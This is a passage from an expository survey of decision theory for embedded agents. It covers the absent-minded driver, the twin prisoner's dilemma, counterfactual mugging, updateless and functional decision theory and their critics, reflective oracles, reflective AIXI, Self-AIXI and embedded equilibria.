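Now suppose he reaches a junction. Under this plan he always reaches the first junction, and he reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips, so three-fifths of his arrivals are at the first. He therefore gives probability 3/5 to being there and reconsiders. If he continues with some new probability $r$ here and at any later junction, he expects

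$$\tfrac35\,(4r-3r^2)+\tfrac25\,(4-3r)$$

The second term covers the case where he is already at the second junction and can no longer take the wrong exit. The sum is highest at $r=1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But if he reasons like this at every junction, he continues with probability 1/3 each time, and his average payoff is only 1. His preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing by arriving, since he was certain to reach a junction.

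The credence of 3/5 was correct only for a driver who continues with probability 2/3. For one who continues with probability 1/3, it should be 3/4, and repeating the calculation with 3/4 gives yet another plan. The plan and the credence agree only when he continues with probability 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the only time-consistent strategy. A commenter on Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) instead let the credence vary with the plan inside the sum, which gives a probability of continuing of about 0.53. The commenter noted that this sum counts a trip twice if it reaches both junctions, although each trip has only one payoff.

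| How the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Plans at the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Re-optimises for both junctions with credence 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Re-optimises until plan and credence agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Maximises the sum with a varying credence | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the problem, in Savage's terms, is that "being at the second junction" is not a state independent of the act, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. His credence about where he is depends on his policy, so he can't treat it as fixed while choosing the policy. The calculation at the bar does not use this credence.

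### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction decides only what he does there. He should therefore take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, and compare the two acts available now:

$$\text{exit: }\tfrac35\cdot 0+\tfrac25\cdot 4=1.6\qquad \text{continue: }\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot 1=1.6$$

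Neither act is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. For any plan $p$ and the matching credence, the expected payoff from continuing exceeds that from exiting by $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. The numerator is the slope of $V$, which is zero at the peak of $V$, and the denominator is the average number of junctions per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that optimal plans pass this test in general.

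The result depends on how the driver assigns his credence. If he instead divides each trip's probability equally among the junctions on it, the first junction gets 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so the best plan is no longer stable.

A plan can pass the test without being good. Suppose the first exit paid 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who always exits is sure that he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get nothing, so he exits and gets 1. Always continuing also passes the test, and it pays 2. To choose between plans that pass, the driver has to compare their payoffs from the start. With the original payoffs, no plan passes if the driver can't randomise. A driver who always continues thinks that exiting now is worth 2, and one who always exits thinks that continuing now is worth 4, so each has a reason to switch.

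Gilboa (1997) avoids the paradox in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* by reformulating the problem so that no decision can recur on the same path. In his version, two agents are equally likely to reach a junction first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) object in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, that this creates a new equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The average payoff in that equilibrium is 2, which no single driver can achieve.

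They also question the assumption that the other junction is fixed. If the driver changes his mind here, why should he expect to act differently in identical circumstances later? For an embedded agent, the answer depends on whether it has a source of randomness. Dai represents the driver with a world program like this one:

```
def drive(i, j):      # i and j are independent random inputs
    if agent(i) == "exit": return 0
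    if agent(j) == "exit": return 4
    return 1
```

The two calls can return different answers because their inputs can differ. If the program had no random inputs, both calls would have to return the same answer, so it would be impossible to hold one fixed while varying the other. Evaluating the whole policy works in both cases. The agent should exit on a third of the random inputs if it has them, and continue if it doesn't.

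### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the driver's problem, both junctions contribute to one person's payoff. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms use the same decision procedure to choose whether to cooperate or defect, but each cares only about her own payoff. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0.

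If a twin thinks the other will cooperate with probability $q$, and that her own choice can't affect this, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $1+4q$. Defecting is better for every $q$, so two causal reasoners both defect and get 1 each. But the twins run the same procedure, so they make the same choice, and a policy of cooperating is worth 3 while a policy of defecting is worth 1. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) cites the philosopher David Lewis for the result that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

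Holding the other choice fixed supported the driver's best plan but undermines the twins'. Suppose the twins share a probability $p$ of cooperating and randomise independently. Raising $p$ slightly lowers each twin's payoff by $1+p$ per unit of increase through her own choice and raises it by $4-p$ per unit through the other's. An evaluation of her own act includes only the loss. The driver's evaluation included the effects of both choices, because he might be at either junction and both affect the same payoff.

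Schwarz (2018) points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that cooperation becomes the better act if each twin cares about the other's outcome as much as her own. With the payoffs here, cooperating gives the twins a combined 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting gives 5 and 2. This makes cooperation rational by changing what the twins value, which evaluating the shared policy does not do.

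Evidential evaluation also favours cooperating, because a twin who cooperates learns that the other has done so too. The correlation need not be perfect. If the twins make the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3s$ and defecting has one of $5-4s$, so cooperating is better when $s > 5/7$.

### Counterfactual mugging

Conditioning on the act does not always recover the best policy. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

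```
def world(coin):
    answer = agent("heads")
    if coin == "heads":
        return -100 if answer == "pay" else 0
    return 10000 if answer == "pay" else 0
```

The call represents the agent's real answer on heads and the prediction on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $\frac12(-100)+\frac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$ dollars and refusing is worth nothing. Even if the predictor is imperfect, and is right with probability $s$ about either kind of agent, paying is better in advance whenever $s$ is above 50.5%.

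Once the agent has seen heads, causal and evidential evaluation both favour refusing, because the agent has ruled out tails and paying loses 100 dollars in every remaining case. In ordinary decision problems where the agent forgets nothing, the best plan stays best while the agent carries it out. That fails here because the agent's answer on heads also determines its payoff on tails.

### Updateless decision theory

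In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed a procedure that would pay. It later became known as updateless decision theory. The agent has source code $S$ and receives an input $X$ containing all its memories and sensory data. It chooses its output $Y$ by considering what would follow if $S$ returned each possible output on $X$.

Any program that calls $S$ with input $X$ receives $Y$, and whatever that program does next is a consequence of the choice. The choice also has consequences in programs that never call $S$ but contain a logically related subroutine. Such a subroutine might always return the same output as $S$, agree with it only on some inputs, or return just the first bit of its output. A predictor's model of the agent might be one of these subroutines.

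The agent's values are defined over a list of world programs $P_1,P_2,\ldots$, one for each way the universe might be. An execution history $E_i$ is the full record of what happens when $P_i$ runs, and the utility function $U$ scores the whole list $E=\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle$. So the agent can care about events it never observes. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of an output as

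$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

Here $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability that the programs would have the execution histories $E$ if the agent returned $Y$ on input $X$. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a mathematical intuition, because the agent usually can't deduce all the consequences of its output.

If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, we can split $U$ into a weight for each program and a utility for its execution history. The weights behave like probabilities, but they are part of the agent's preferences. Dai suggests that the list should by default cover all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that all of them exist physically.

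The theory is called updateless because the agent never lowers the weight of a program that conflicts with its input. In ordinary cases it does not need to, because a program whose execution does not depend on the agent's answer to $X$ adds the same amount to the value of every output and so does not affect the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the tails case does depend on the answer to "heads", so it affects the choice and the agent pays.

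An agent that never updates can still learn from what it sees. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best function from past draws to predictions returns the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. After one red ball it returns 4/9, the same probability a Bayesian would give. The function already includes the response to evidence, so the agent does not need to revise its weights on the programs.

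This first version chooses one output at a time, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose a world program calls the agent once with the input "left" and once with "right", and pays 10 if the outputs differ. Knowing only that one of its outputs is A does not settle what it would do on the other input, and similar reasoning on both inputs may produce A twice. Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, chooses a complete map $f$ from inputs to outputs. McAllister writes its value as

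$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The agent finds the best map $f^*$ without using its input, and then returns $f^*(X)$. In the example, two of the four possible maps for outputs A and B yield 10, and the agent picks one of them. The options are now full policies, but there are many of them, since $m$ possible outputs and $n$ possible inputs give $m^n$ maps.

The theory meets three of the four tests of coherence. It states values without a designated input channel, the map can respond to evidence, and the agent doesn't need a belief about which map it will choose, so choosing can't falsify such a belief. Whether the theory meets the fourth test, that every option has a definite value, depends on $M$. Dai leaves open how to construct $M$ and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

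### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. It builds on Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which he summarised in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best outcome. Utilities attach to outcomes, as in ordinary decision theory, so the agent does not need a list of world programs or preferences over their execution histories.

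In this theory, two systems, such as an agent and its predictor, "subjunctively depend" on a function if they both compute it. For example, two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. If one calculator is faulty, the connection is weaker but still exists, so the theory also applies to a predictor that is right only 99% of the time.

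An agent that follows functional decision theory ignores a correlation between its action and an outcome unless the outcome depends on what its decision function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that works like the parasite in the kitten problem. The lesion makes people like smoking and usually gives them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Unlike an evidential agent, this agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute its decision function and the chance of cancer is the same whatever the function returns. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's model represents that function.

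To show that the two cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent binding commitments in advance. The agent would accept a commitment to take one box, just as it buys the contract in Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. It would reject a commitment not to smoke, because not smoking would not prevent cancer.

"Cheating Death in Damascus" (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) defends functional decision theory. In the Death in Damascus problem, if the man's decision function returned a different city, the appointment book would almost certainly list that city instead, so he has a 1% chance of survival in either city. If travel costs anything, he should stay, and deciding to stay gives him no reason to change his mind.

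### What would follow from a different output

Both theories require the agent to suppose that its function returns something it does not return. If the function is deterministic, this supposition is mathematically false. Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, argues that nobody has a good model of such suppositions. The problem, as with spurious proofs, is that anything follows from a falsehood. If the agent in fact takes one box, supposing that the function returns "take two boxes" implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

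Schwarz adds that the resulting probabilities would break the standard rules. If the agent stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that its function returns a different output, it gives probability one to the axioms but not to one of their consequences. It is also unclear whether the function's outputs in other problems should stay the same under the supposition. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) concludes that the theory is only a "promissory note" without an account of these counterfactuals.

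Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is an open problem. A partial reply is that many cases do not require an impossible supposition. If a world program calls the agent explicitly, as in `drive` and `world`, the modeller can replace the calls with a chosen map and run the result. The modeller is then comparing different programs, each with a definite output. UDT1.1 also answers Schwarz's question about other problems, because each option specifies the output for every input.

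Substitution doesn't work when the dependence is hidden, for example when the predictor uses a different program that provably gives the same answers. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given act, which doesn't require supposing a mathematical falsehood. This works well for a predictor that examined the agent, because if the agent were of a different kind, the predictor would have seen that. It works less well for the twins, because supposing that one is a cooperator doesn't settle whether the other is one too, unless the supposition also covers whatever made them alike. The objection therefore still applies to any problem where finding the copies is part of the task.

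### Which processes run the function

MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same function. For example, a foreign calculator might display a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, or the same answers in a different notation if the sign has the opposite meaning there. The machine's physical workings don't determine which description is correct. If the same is true of the predictor's model, it is indeterminate whether an agent following functional decision theory should take one box.

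This example shows that requiring sameness is too strict. The foreign calculator's display still depends on the sum in a known way, whatever the minus sign means. If a predictor records "one box" with a mark that usually means "two boxes", but fills the box by the appropriate rule, the contents still vary with the agent's output. Dai's logical consequences already include such cases, because a related subroutine need not return the same output as $S$.

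A more serious difficulty is that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many programs at once, because its states can be mapped to a program's states in many ways. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm under one such mapping. If we then suppose that the algorithm gives a different output, we must suppose that the economy is different too. World programs avoid this problem only because the modeller has already written down where the agent's algorithm is called. An agent that knows only physics would have to work out where its algorithm is running.

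MacAskill also points out that a predictor can do better than chance without modelling the agent's reasoning. For example, it might check only nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory then favours taking both boxes, and MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation. But taking both seems right by the theory's own standard. The predictor treats all Scots alike, so a Scot who takes both boxes gets 1,000 dollars more than one who takes only the opaque box.

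He further objects that a process could become more like a predictor by tiny steps, and at some step the recommended choice would suddenly change. An agent can make this change less abrupt by being uncertain whether the contents of the box depend on its output. If it assigns probability $w$ to this dependence, and thinks the contents are otherwise fixed, taking one box gains $1{,}000{,}000w$ dollars on average and costs 1,000. The expected values of the choices change smoothly with $w$, and the recommended choice changes when $w$ passes 0.1%. This does not help if there is no fact about whether the contents depend on the agent's output.

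### Paying after the coin has landed

To many people, the most persuasive objection is that paying the mugger on heads throws away 100 dollars. Schwarz argues similarly that someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and who will never be in such a situation again, should pay. Functional decision theory implies that the person should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

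MacAskill's version has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs 100 dollars. A predictor put a bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent would take Right, and it left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory implies that the agent should take Left and burn to death. MacAskill thinks this violates an obvious principle, that an agent who is certain what each option leads to should choose the one with the best result.

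Taking Left looks better when judged in advance, because it costs nothing unless the predictor errs, while taking Right always costs 100 dollars. Taking Right is the better policy only if burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars. But this calculation does not answer MacAskill's objection, because the agent in his example already knows that the predictor has erred.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory by how much utility its followers achieve. They accept that one can always invent a predictor that rewards a silly rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first option, but argue that Newcomb's predictor is fair because it responds only to the choice it expects, not to the reasoning behind it. Schwarz replies that the result depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who see heads, those who refuse to pay end up 100 dollars better off, while across all tosses, those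 who pay earn 4,950 dollars more on average. Both figures are correct, so we can't use utility achieved to decide which comparison matters.

Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make his life miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even miserably. If he follows the theory, he therefore has children, and his life is worse than that of someone in the same position who follows causal decision theory. Functional decision theory serves his preference for existing only by counting his existence as a reason to have children, although he already knows that he exists.

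A commenter on Schwarz's page quotes one reply to the blackmail objection, which is that the person might be a hypothetical version of the victim whose response the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is certain he is real. In counterfactual mugging, such certainty may be unjustified. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, the copy receives the same input, "heads". An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and cares about the real bank balance, again values paying at 4,950 dollars. This argument fails if the predictor made its prediction without running the program, for example by proving what it would return.

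MacAskill separates which act is right from which decision procedure is best to have. One can consistently hold that it is good to be an agent that pays and that each payment is a mistake, but this leaves the agent in conflict with itself. Before the toss, an agent that expects to refuse on heads would pay up to 4,950 dollars for a device that forced it to pay. After heads, it would want to disable the device, even though none of its beliefs had turned out to be false. An agent that chooses its policy in advance and follows it avoids this conflict.

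Even so, the value an agent assigns to a policy depends on what the agent knows when it evaluates the policy. Suppose the predictor uses the parity of a distant digit of $\pi$ instead of a coin. An agent that settles its policy before computing the digit treats the two cases as equally likely and commits to paying. An agent that computes the digit first and finds that it is in the case where it is asked to pay sees no benefit in paying. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify how much mathematics the agent should do before it chooses its policy.

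## World models that contain the agent using them

An agent inside its world needs a model that covers its own behaviour. If other agents are trying to predict that behaviour, the model must also cover their predictions, which depend on what the agent does. A Bayesian learner can rely on such a model only if realizability holds, meaning that one of its hypotheses is true. Planning tends to break realizability, because the best response to a set of hypotheses is often a policy that none of them describes.

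*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) begins with two agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each believes that the other cooperates until some fixed round (possibly never reached) or until it meets a defection, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities an agent gives these policies, its best response is another policy of the same kind, so each agent's hypotheses include the policy the other actually follows. If the hypotheses also include tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response is no longer among them.

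Adding the missing policy does not solve the problem. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, if the second agent adds the first agent's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its own best policy may change too. The first agent must then add that new policy, which changes its beliefs, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents who use that class.

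AIXI's class of hypotheses is enormous, but it has the same gap, so it leaves out any world that contains a second AIXI. The problem is how AIXI chooses actions. It predicts with a mixture of all its hypotheses, and this mixture is itself in the class, because a program can approximate it from below, as it can each hypothesis, by printing estimates that only rise towards the true value. But to act, AIXI must find the action with the highest value, and rising estimates never settle this at any finite stage, because an action with a lower estimate may still turn out to have the higher value. AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can print a series of guesses that converges on what AIXI does.

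Some theorists respond by reasoning with sets of distributions, so that no single hypothesis has to be exactly true. Others have looked for a class of hypotheses large enough to contain the agents that plan with it. Game theorists have a strong reason to want such a class, because Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that if players of a repeated game give positive probability to each other's true policies and respond optimally to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own policy.

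### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Giving AIXI a halting oracle, the imaginary device that Slepnev's agent needs, would not let it predict machines that also use a halting oracle, because that takes a stronger oracle. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it can answer questions about machines that consult it.

A query to a reflective oracle $O$ consists of a machine $T$, which may toss coins and consult $O$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It amounts to the question "does $T$ output 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$?" Leike and colleagues call $O$ reflective if, for every query,

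$$P(T(x)=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=1\qquad P(T(x)=0)>1-p\ \Rightarrow\ O(T,x,p)=0$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle may return either answer or choose at random. This happens if $p$ is exactly the probability of a 1, and it can happen if $T$ may run forever without any output.

The obvious threat is a machine that does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts:

```
def T():
    if oracle(T, 1/2) == 1: return 0
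    return 1
```

Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $q<1/2$, the machine outputs 1 with probability above one half. The oracle must then always return 1, so $q=1$, which is a contradiction.
- If $q>1/2$, the machine outputs 0 with probability above one half. The oracle must then always return 0, so $q=0$, which is again a contradiction.
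- If $q=1/2$, both outputs have probability one half. Neither condition applies, and the oracle may toss a fair coin.

The oracle can answer consistently only by flipping a fair coin. If the machine used a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give $q=0.3$. This resembles Death in Damascus, where neither city looks better at $q=0.5$, but here the oracle supplies the randomness that a deterministic agent may lack.

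Reflective oracles were known to exist, but the existing proof gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues construct one by searching through an ordered list of all queries. At stage $k$, the search assigns each of the first $k$ queries an answer probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, and checks that the answers are consistent so far. If no consistent extension to the next stage exists, the search backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so the early answers eventually stop changing, and they converge to a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit computable, which means a program can approximate it to any accuracy, but there is no way to know how long the program must run.

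The oracle is this easy to approximate, despite having so much information about programs, because its freedom to randomise removes enough information that it can't be used to decide whether programs halt. If it could, a machine could use that ability to compute the oracle's answer about the machine itself, without querying the oracle, and then do the opposite with certainty. No answer from the oracle, even a random one, would be consistent with what the machine did.

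### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015) to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds containing agents like itself. The hypotheses are all the environments that a machine with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. Like AIXI, the agent weights them by a simplicity prior and updates by Bayes' rule.

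The probabilities in these hypotheses always sum to one, even if a machine sometimes produces no output. The agent searches for the threshold $p$ at which the oracle's answer switches from 1 to 0, and treats $p$ as the probability of a 1. The oracle thereby reassigns the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the probability of death, to ordinary percepts. This makes the values of policies simpler to define, but the reassignment is arbitrary, and an agent that could really stop receiving percepts can no longer represent that possibility as a shortfall in probability.

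Leike and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent needs nothing stronger than the oracle. Suppose there are two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1. A machine with the oracle can output 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

The agent queries the oracle about this machine with a threshold of one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.7 and $\beta$ is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If $\beta$ is better, the probability is below one half, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes $\beta$. If they are equal, either answer is acceptable. Because the oracle's answer has to be correct only when the two values differ, the agent never has to determine which of two rising estimates is larger.

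The agent's policy is therefore no harder to compute than its hypotheses. When several such agents play a computable game, each agent's environment is in its hypothesis class. If the agents know the game and one another's policies, they can all have optimal policies at once, even though each policy is defined in terms of the others. These policies form a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and "perhaps underappreciated" approach to embeddedness. They point out that it is easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be, although it considers more worlds.

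Realizability does not ensure good choices, however. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which the first agent wins a round if the two pennies show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Neither agent knows at the start that it is playing this game. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds and the second wins one-third. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but neither does, because each has a prior that assigns high probability to receiving zero reward forever after any deviation. Leike and colleagues call such priors dogmatic. The agents accurately predict what they observe, but because they never deviate, they never find out that the punishment would not occur.

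Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, instead of maximising value under the whole mixture. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using this method in an unknown computable game come arbitrarily close to best responses with probability approaching one. The agents may still not learn how the others would behave in situations that never arise.

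### Self-AIXI and the 2025 result

Reflective AIXI can model other agents, but it plans by searching over its own future actions, so it doesn't need to predict them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt et al., 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that does predict its own actions. Self-AIXI keeps one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be running. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will then behave as the second mixture predicts.

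The agent improves only its next action, but each improvement becomes part of the history that its self-model learns from. Once the model predicts that the agent will make one-step improvements, adding another improvement is like planning two steps ahead, then three. Catt and colleagues show that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under further assumptions, including that its own policy lies within its class of policies. They do not construct a class that satisfies this assumption.

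Reflective oracles provide such a class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025) proves the grain-of-truth result for Self-AIXI. It also extends the limit-computable oracle from binary symbols to larger alphabets, which makes the oracle easier to apply to games with more than two actions.

Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It updates its beliefs about its policy from its actions and its beliefs about its environment from its percepts. If its opponent is a copy of its own program, this arrangement gives it no way to use its beliefs about itself to predict the opponent's next move.

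### Beliefs over whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues remove this separation. Each hypothesis of their embedded Bayesian agent is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent combines the universes into a weighted mixture $\rho$ and, like Joint AIXI, updates the weights using both actions and percepts. The mixture yields a self-model $\rho(a\mid h)$, the probability the agent assigns to taking action $a$ after history $h$.

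To plan, the agent keeps its percept predictions but replaces its self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, with a candidate policy. It computes the expected discounted reward of each candidate and chooses the policy with the highest. Meulemans and colleagues call the result an embedded best response. For every action to have a definite value, $\rho$ must give every history a positive probability. They call this condition a grain of uncertainty, and including one universe that behaves completely at random satisfies it.

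If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of the whole future, including its own actions, converge to the truth. Unlike AIXI's environment, the true universe here depends on the agent's prior, because the prior helps determine the agent's policy, and the policy is part of the universe the agent has to predict. Changing the prior therefore changes which universe must be among the hypotheses.

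Meulemans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets nothing. Two identical agents care only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy and $1-\alpha$ that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over policies. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy would keep defecting through $k$ rounds of mutual defection. After $k$ such rounds, the probability that the other is a copy has become

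$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Let $r$ be the probability that an independent opponent would now cooperate. If the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability $\beta_k+(1-\beta_k)r$, so cooperating is worth twice that. If the agent defects, a copy defects too, so defecting is worth $1+2(1-\beta_k)r$. Cooperating is therefore worth $2\beta_k-1$ more than defecting, so the agent cooperates once it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

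Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and that $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability of facing a copy rises from 20% to 33%, 45% and 56%, so both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. Agents whose prior gave a weight of 0.3 to policies that defect forever would never assign a probability of 50% to facing a copy, so they would defect forever themselves. Both outcomes are consistent with the agents' beliefs, and which one they reach depends on the prior.

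### Planning a few steps ahead

Searching over every future policy is demanding even for an idealised agent, so Meulemans and colleagues also define embedded agents that plan $k$ steps ahead and, like Self-AIXI, use the self-model for everything after that. To prove that these agents approach the full planner's behaviour, they must assume that the agent has reasonable beliefs about actions it seldom takes.

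The gap after a history is the best achievable value minus the value of carrying on as the self-model predicts. Under the "sensibly off-policy" condition, from some time on, the expected gap after the action that makes it largest is at most $1+c$ times the expected gap after the agent's usual behaviour, where $c < 1/\gamma-1$ and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With $\gamma=0.9$, departing from its usual behaviour may enlarge the expected gap by less than about 11%.

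Discounting gives the bound. Once the self-model has learned the agent's one-step improvements, the present gap is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap any next action leads to. Under the condition, this gap is at most $\gamma(1+c)$ times the expected gap on the usual path. Since this factor is below one and gaps are bounded, repeating the argument shows that the gap tends to zero.

Nobody has shown that a useful class of hypotheses satisfies this condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that mixtures with Solomonoff's simplicity prior, the natural choice for a universal agent, violate it. However, the convergence result holds without the condition if the planning horizon keeps growing and errors in the calculation shrink to zero.

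### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action holds the others' policies fixed. An embedded agent may think that if it had acted differently, the others would have too, so Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with two other equilibria.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to that agent's beliefs, and those beliefs match the actual distribution of histories. The agents may disagree about the consequences of actions that none of them takes.

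In an *embedded equilibrium*, all the agents know the same set of allowed universes and the same distribution $q$ over them. To evaluate an action that occurs with positive probability, they use the true probabilities conditional on that action. For an action with zero probability, they use the conditional probabilities given by $q$. The true universe must be in the allowed set, and each agent's policy must be a best response when actions are evaluated this way.

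For the twins, let $q$ give probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. If both cooperate, each gets 2. A twin who considers defecting infers from $q$ that her twin would defect too, so she expects 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because she would expect 3 from defecting if the other twin's action were held fixed. If $q$ instead makes the twins' actions independent, the embedded best response is to defect. Like Savage's states, $q$ contains the answers to the counterfactual questions, and it has to be supplied from somewhere. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that it may come from nature, as with genetic kinship, or from a designer.

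The main convergence theorem concerns repeated games in which every player sees all actions and knows her own payoffs. If the agents' mixtures contain the true universe and a grain of uncertainty, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, their policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium, except that the beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to $\varepsilon$ for any event. If all the agents also have the same mixture, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

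A similar theorem covers agents with private observations and unknown rewards, but in that setting the equilibrium excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. The dogmatic beliefs from the matching pennies example are enough, because each agent expects disaster if it deviates and so never deviates. They suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents, but this has not yet been done.

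In this wider setting, an ordinary agent outside its world can behave like the embedded one. If it believes that its environment contains a mechanism that copies its action and plays the copy against it, it will cooperate with its twin under the same conditions as before. It does so because it falsely believes that its choice causes its twin's, whereas the embedded agent behaves the same way with correct beliefs about causation.

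### Why simple universes contain similar agents

The agents in the example cooperate only if their prior gives enough weight to universes that contain copies of them. Meulemans and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a simplicity prior gives such universes more weight because their programs are shorter. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent can describe the agent once and use the description twice, while a program for a universe with two unrelated agents of the same complexity has to describe both.

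To make this exact, they treat the agent's policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$ as random variables with joint prior $w(\pi,\nu)$ and compute their mutual information:

$$I(\pi;\nu)=\sum_{\pi,\nu}w(\pi,\nu)\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

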